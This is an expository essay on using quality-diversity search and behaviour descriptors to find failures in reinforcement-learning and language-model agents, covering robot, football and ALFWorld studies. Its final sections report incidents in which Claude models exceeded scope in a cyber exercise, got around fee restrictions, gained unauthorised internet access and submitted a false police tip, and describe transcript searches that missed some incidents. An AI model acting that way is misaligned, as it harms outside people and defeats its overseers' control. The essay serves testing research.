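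In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally, for example in which input features affect their decisions. Groups of these policies coped better with changed conditions than single policies did. A descriptor computed from rollouts under the original conditions cannot distinguish these policies. A short distance between two policies' descriptors therefore shows only that the policies behaved alike under the conditions tested, and they may differ under others.

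A low score can also need explaining. The policies in AutoQD's HalfCheetah archive had a mean return of 903, compared with 2,526 for the search on hand-written descriptors. That number shows that the policies were slow, but Hedayatian and Nikolaidis had to watch rollouts to discover the sliding gaits, which were propelled by small, rapid leg movements. Someone who knows this can try changing the descriptor or the reward, whereas the score alone suggests only running the search for longer.

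### From different behaviour to failure modes

Diverse archives were not designed to catalogue the ways an agent can fail, and treating them as such a catalogue leaves several gaps in the reasoning.

The distance between two policies measures how much they differ, not whether either is harmful. A robot that takes a wide turn may be as far from the careful robot as the trespassing one is. Mone and colleagues state that their method can't determine whether a difference is harmful, because that depends on what the people affected want. In their submarine example, the method flags two policies that earn nearly equal returns but go opposite ways. Part of the map turns out to be restricted territory, and a person who knows this recognises the problem.

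Distance between policies can be more informative when one of them is trusted. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) built nine faulty rewards across four environments, including traffic control and blood glucose monitoring, and proposed the task of detecting whether a policy is aberrant, given a trusted policy of moderate performance. A tester could similarly rank archived policies by their distance from a policy whose behaviour people have already approved, which would put familiar behaviour at the bottom of the list. Someone would still have to check the policies at the top, because a better way of doing the task would also rank high.

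TeLAPA's success threshold creates a different gap. Its archive can contain questionable ways of succeeding, such as trespassing, but almost no ordinary failures.

The obvious remedy is a second archive for rejected policies. It would need few extra environment steps, because TeLAPA already runs each candidate for 50 episodes before deciding whether to reject it. However, random changes to a network can break it in many uninteresting ways. A minimum success rate, such as 50%, would exclude policies that barely function. Alternatively, the tester could store failed rollouts instead of failed policies. If a policy succeeds in 48 of 50 episodes, the other two show how a competent agent fails, which averaging would largely hide. Rarer failures might not occur in those 50 episodes at all.

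The hardest objection to answer is that the archive's policies are not the agent that will be deployed. TeLAPA's policies are mutated copies of a trained policy. If a copy drives through the ropes, that shows what nearby weights do, but the deployed agent has different weights and may never do it. Random noise is also a poor model of how the agent might change later, because further training moves the weights in particular directions.

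Even so, the mutated copy provides a measure that applies to any agent. Once someone has watched the copy and defined "time inside the ropes", the tester can compute that number from the deployed agent's own rollouts. The copy also shows that the reward permits trespassing, which matters if the developers plan to retrain the agent. For that purpose, policies from several complete training runs would be better evidence than mutated ones. Each policy in the Pareto sets of Mone and colleagues was trained with a different weighting of the objectives. These sets suggest that a flagged pair may indicate an unstable reward, in which a slight change of weights produces very different behaviour. To learn how one finished agent fails, testers can instead hold the agent fixed and search over situations.

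An empty region or grid cell doesn't prove that a behaviour is impossible. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis believe, for example, that AutoQD missed Walker2d gaits in which the legs lift fully. In a learned latent space, an empty region may also correspond to no possible rollout, and nothing distinguishes such regions from those the search missed.

A direct search gives better evidence. To find out whether a robot can trespass and still score 0.80, a tester can train one with a bonus for time inside the ropes and a penalty for scoring below 0.80. If the trained robot does both, the answer is yes. If several attempts with different methods fail, trespassing at that score is probably hard to learn, though it may still be possible. Proving that a behaviour is impossible at a given score is feasible only in small problems such as Deep Sea Treasure, where researchers could compute the optimal policies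 exactly.

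## Can diversity search expose the failures of one finished agent?

Quality-diversity search can also test a single finished agent. The agent's weights stay fixed, and the search varies the situations it meets. The archive then holds situations instead of policies. A descriptor sorts them into cells, and each cell keeps the situation with the highest score, which measures how badly the agent fails.

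Suppose a company has chosen the careful delivery robot, and a tester wants to know whether it ever enters the roped-off area. The search moves the ropes, the starting point and the people in the hall. The descriptor has two numbers, the width of the free passage beside the ropes and the number of people standing in it. The score is the time the robot spends inside the ropes. After a few thousand layouts, the archive might contain these worst cases:

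| | Passage over 2 m wide | 1 to 2 m | Under 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the passage | 0 s | 0 s | 3 s |
| One or more people | 0 s | 4 s | 9 s |

The tester learns that this robot cuts through the ropes when the passage is narrow or crowded. The tester can't learn that from an archive of mutated policies, because their weights differ from this robot's.

An archive of situations covers only one policy. If the chosen robot stays outside the ropes in every layout, every cell in the grid is zero, even if the reward permits trespassing and the next round of training produces a robot that does it. An archive of policies could reveal that risk. The tester also has to define severity before the search starts, so they must already know that the ropes matter.

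### A robot arm that stops at the wrong bottle

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that helps a person reach for a bottle. The person steers with a joystick while the robot infers which bottle they want and moves towards it. The robot ran a published planning algorithm, hindsight optimisation, rather than a trained network, but the search treats the tested system as a black box, so it would work the same way for either.

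Each scenario specified the positions of two or three bottles and five sideways errors, of up to 5 cm each, in the path of a simulated user. The score was the time the arm took to reach the user's target bottle, with a limit of ten seconds, so a complete failure scored highest. The first of two hand-written descriptors was the distance from the target to the nearest other bottle. The second was either the overall size of the user's errors or an estimate of how rationally the user steered.

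Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, an optimiser that looks for a single worst scenario. Each method generated 10,000 scenarios per trial. The table gives the share of cells filled, averaged over five trials:

| Descriptor | Random | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance and error size, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
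| Distance and error size, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

Random sampling covers so little because evenly spread inputs don't give evenly spread descriptors. The overall error size is the square root of the sum of the five squared errors. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5 cm, the overall size is typically about 6.5 cm. Only about 17 in 10,000 random scenarios would have a user who steers almost perfectly, with an overall error below 2 cm.

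In the most surprising failure, one bottle stood closely behind the other and the user steered almost perfectly towards the far one, but the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed the scenario and traced the fault to the robot's cost function, which drops when the arm is close to any bottle. As the arm passed the near bottle, the algorithm assigned that bottle nearly all the probability of being the user's target. Removing the drop from the cost function fixed the failure.

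The simulated user contributed to the problem by pushing more weakly near each point on the planned path. A real person could free the arm by pushing at full strength, but this would mean working against the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also reproduced some of the generated scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick, which makes it less likely that these failures were quirks of the simulator.

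Neither descriptor measured whether the bottles stood in line. The archive contained the failure because it covered users who steer well, and the researchers recognised the cause only by replaying the failure. They suggest using the bottles' alignment as a descriptor in a follow-up search. The inspection of policy archives also moved from watching behaviour to measuring it, but here every failure belongs to the system under test.

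### Regret as a measure of severity

A poor result doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. A football team that starts with an opposing striker alone in front of its goal will probably concede however well it plays. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, therefore scored situations by regret, the gap between what the agent achieves and what another policy achieves from the same start. Their method, MADRID, estimates it as

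regret(θ) = V(π_R, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T)

Here θ is the starting situation, π_T is the tested policy and π_R is a reference policy. V is the average result for the first team named, with 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 for neither. If the reference team scores against the tested team in three of four runs, and the tested team playing itself never scores or concedes, the regret is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. True regret would use the best possible policy, which is unknown, so the reference gives a lower bound on it.

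MADRID tested TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football. Each situation consisted of the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. MADRID mutated these positions with random noise and ran each situation for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. The descriptor, again hand-written, was the position of the ball, which placed each situation in one of 160 cells on the pitch. The archive had a separate set of these cells for each of 51 reference policies, for a total of 8,160 cells. Of these policies, 48 were earlier versions of TiZero and three were simple bots supplied with the game.

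In random situations, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was better than the reference policies. A nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, and the reference team scored in these situations about 70% of the time. A version that kept the archive but drew every new situation at random did nearly as well at first and then fell behind, so mutating known failures helped to find worse ones.

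Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the situations with the highest regret. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal when under no pressure, and failed to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball. It also shot from narrow angles where a reference policy first moved to a better position. The descriptor recorded only the ball's starting position, so people had to watch the play to name these failures.

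The 90% figure covers situations the search selected because TiZero did badly in them, so it is not TiZero's failure rate in matches. Random mutation can also put players where they would never be in a real game. Chance inflates the regret estimates too, because MADRID averages regret over four repetitions and keeps the highest value in each cell. If both the reference team and TiZero score in half their runs from some position and never concede, the true regret is 0, but four runs of each would give an estimate of 0.5 or more about 14% of the time. A tester should rerun the stored situations before counting them as failures.

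The reference policies also suggest a way to combine the two kinds of archive. Some layouts may force any robot through the ropes, and trespassing there isn't the chosen robot's fault. If an archive of varied policies contains one that reaches the dock without trespassing in a layout where the chosen robot trespassed, the tester knows the chosen robot had an alternative. This combination is a proposal. MADRID's reference policies were mostly stages of a single training run, and Samvelyan and colleagues didn't select them with a quality-diversity search.

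### Predicting the agent's behaviour

Running the agent in every candidate situation can be slow. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, reduced the number of runs with a network that predicts how a fixed agent will behave in a new environment. Their method, DSAGE, repeats three steps:

1. Run a quality-diversity search on the network's predictions alone, and store the results in a provisional archive.
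2. Choose environments from all parts of that archive, run the real agent in them, and file them in the final archive by what the agent actually did.
3. Retrain the network on the new results.

The network first predicts a map of how often the agent will visit each tile, then uses it to predict the score and the descriptor. Its predictions of path length in a maze were off by 97 steps on average, on a scale from 0 to 648, compared with about 152 steps without the map. Since the final archive uses only real runs, a wrong prediction can waste a run but can't create a false failure.

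In the maze task, DSAGE needed about 34,000 evaluations to reach the QD score that MAP-Elites reached after 100,000. In levels of a Mario game, it needed about 2,500 to reach a score that a variant of MAP-Elites reached after about 5,800. The maze agent was a trained network, and the Mario agent was a planning program.

Bhatt and colleagues scored a maze 1 if it was solvable and 0 if it wasn't, and scored a Mario level higher the more of it the agent completed, so neither score rewarded severe failures. For mazes, failure was part of the descriptor, which consisted of the number of wall tiles and the agent's average path length, with 648 standing for a failure to reach the goal. The archive included a maze with very few walls in which the agent got stuck in the top half, and a cluttered one with several dead ends that it solved, so mazes with more walls were not always harder for the agent.

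In all three studies, people wrote the descriptors. DSAGE learned to predict them, but its designers had chosen what to predict.

A descriptor could be learned from the agent's rollout in each situation. In MADRID's archive, an own goal and an offside pass that start from the same ball position compete for one cell, so only the one with the higher regret is kept. An encoder that separated the two kinds of play could keep both. However, it might instead sort the rollouts by where the players started, since that differs in every situation. To prevent this, the encoder could be trained on several policies that start from identical positions, with rollouts of different policies as negative pairs. It could then no longer use the starting position to tell the two rollouts apart. Both the descriptor and this remedy are proposals.

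### Agents whose rollouts are text

A language-model agent reads a written task, writes an action such as a command or a search, reads the result and continues. Its rollout is a transcript that may be many pages long. Testers can vary the agent's behaviour by changing the wording of the task, choosing another task or using an earlier checkpoint of the model, so they seldom need to add noise to the model's weights. Even with all of these fixed, two runs can differ because the model usually samples its words at random.

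A few runs of a situation can miss a serious failure. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Building an archive of situations for such an agent would therefore require running each candidate situation repeatedly.

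In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used behaviour descriptors to train language-model agents. One set of tasks came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The two hand-written descriptors were the share of the agent's actions that fell into each of 15 types, such as "go to", "open" and "take", and the share of its movements that went to each location.

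Take the task of putting a spray bottle in a cabinet. One rollout goes to the countertop and the dresser, takes the bottle, goes to the cabinet, opens it and puts the bottle inside. Another makes the same moves but visits the toilet instead of the dresser. A third skips the countertop and goes straight to the toilet:

| Rollout | Countertop | Dresser | Toilet | Cabinet | Share of "go to" actions |
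|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countertop, then dresser | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 3 of 6 |
| Countertop, then toilet | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 of 6 |
| Straight to the toilet | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 of 5 |

When routes are compared by location, the dresser route is 0.47 from the route through the countertop and toilet, and 0.71 from the direct route. When they are compared by action type, those distances are 0 and 0.12. If the dresser were off limits, a tester comparing only action types could not tell an agent that searched it from one that searched the toilet instead.

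The training method, TJPO, draws eight rollouts of each task and gives every rollout a credit equal to its average distance from the other seven:

cᵢ = (1/7) · Σⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

Here zᵢ is the descriptor of rollout i. If seven rollouts take the dresser route and one replaces the dresser with the toilet, that one gets a credit of 0.47 and each of the others gets 0.07. TJPO standardises the credits within the group and adds a multiple of each to the signal that determines how strongly training reinforces that rollout. Each rollout needs its own credit because this kind of training compares it with the group's average, so a bonus shared by all eight would cancel out.

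The table gives results on ALFWorld for a model with seven billion parameters, over 128 tasks with eight rollouts each. Diversity is the average distance between successful rollouts of the same task:

| Training | Success | Diversity of action types | Diversity of locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without diversity credit | 91.6% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Credit for varied action types | 86.8% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
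| Credit for varied locations | 90.5% | 0.060 | 0.132 |

Each credit mostly increased the kind of diversity it rewarded. Penalising repeated words during the original model's text generation had little effect on either measure, so more varied wording did not produce more varied behaviour.

Fu and colleagues also tested a model trained with a stronger location credit on 15 tasks that had at least two verified solutions. When the user put certain locations off limits, the share of runs that succeeded and complied rose from 77.1% to 85.4%. When the environment made locations unavailable, success rose from 77.9% to 85.4%. Success on the unchanged tasks fell slightly, from 99.2% to 97.5%. These results come from a single training run per method, so chance in training may explain some of the difference.

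For a tester, the main limitation of TJPO is that it aims at varied ways of succeeding. Fu and colleagues measured diversity only among successful rollouts and did not use the descriptors to look for failures. A tester who knows that the dresser is off limits can still read the share of visits to it directly. But the counts ignore the order of events and most of what the agent writes, and either can determine whether the agent's conduct is acceptable.

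### When the task score looks fine

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal. If an evaluation scored only whether the agent obtained the data, a model that got around the fee would score higher than one that stopped and reported the obstacle.

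Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. A score for completing the invented task could have counted the submission as a success.

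A list of forbidden actions could also have missed the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", although they did forbid logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Counting action types would also have helped little, because filling in a false police tip involves much the same actions as filling in a harmless search box. The two differ in what the form is for and whether the text is true.

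These cases show what a task score can leave out. They aren't examples of behaviour descriptors finding a failure.

### Searching and grouping transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier set of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic looked for these incidents by searching its transcripts for a known warning sign. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents, but the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed some, which contained a fourth incident.

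Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Recovering known cases is a useful check on a search, much like testing an encoder with a planted difference, but four cases are too few to estimate how many the search would miss. The first stage also depended on knowing which signs to look for, so it could have missed an agent that misbehaved without leaving a web address or similar trace in its transcript.

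Clustering might help find failures that nobody has thought to look for. A tester could run an agent many times on one task, embed the transcripts, group similar ones and read a few from each group. With the 43 runs of the cybersecurity exercise, an ideal encoder would put the nine that went out of scope in groups of their own, so the tester could discover the problem by reading only a handful of transcripts. This is a proposal, and several things could go wrong with it.

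The most obvious risk is that the encoder groups transcripts by topic rather than conduct. It might separate a false tip about a murder from a false complaint to a shop because they share few words, but group two transcripts about the same murder page even if only one ends in a false tip. Comparing runs of a single task removes most differences in topic, but it can't show that the same misconduct recurs across tasks.

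Long transcripts are another problem. If an encoder averages over 200 steps, one improper step contributes only 0.5% of the average. Training on random crops could make this worse when the improper step comes at the end, as form submissions often do.

Positive pairs are also harder to choose than they are for robots. Pairing two runs of the same task would teach the encoder to ignore differences between runs, including whether the agent stayed within scope. Pairing two crops of one transcript avoids that, but rewards the encoder for recognising recurring names and phrases. People could compare transcripts to teach the encoder that conduct matters more than topic, but they would have to read long transcripts to do so.

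None of these studies provides direct evidence that contrastive descriptors find failures in language-model agents. TeLAPA and the work of Mone and colleagues used contrastive training only in grid worlds and on simulated robots, where each step of a rollout is a short list of numbers rather than text.
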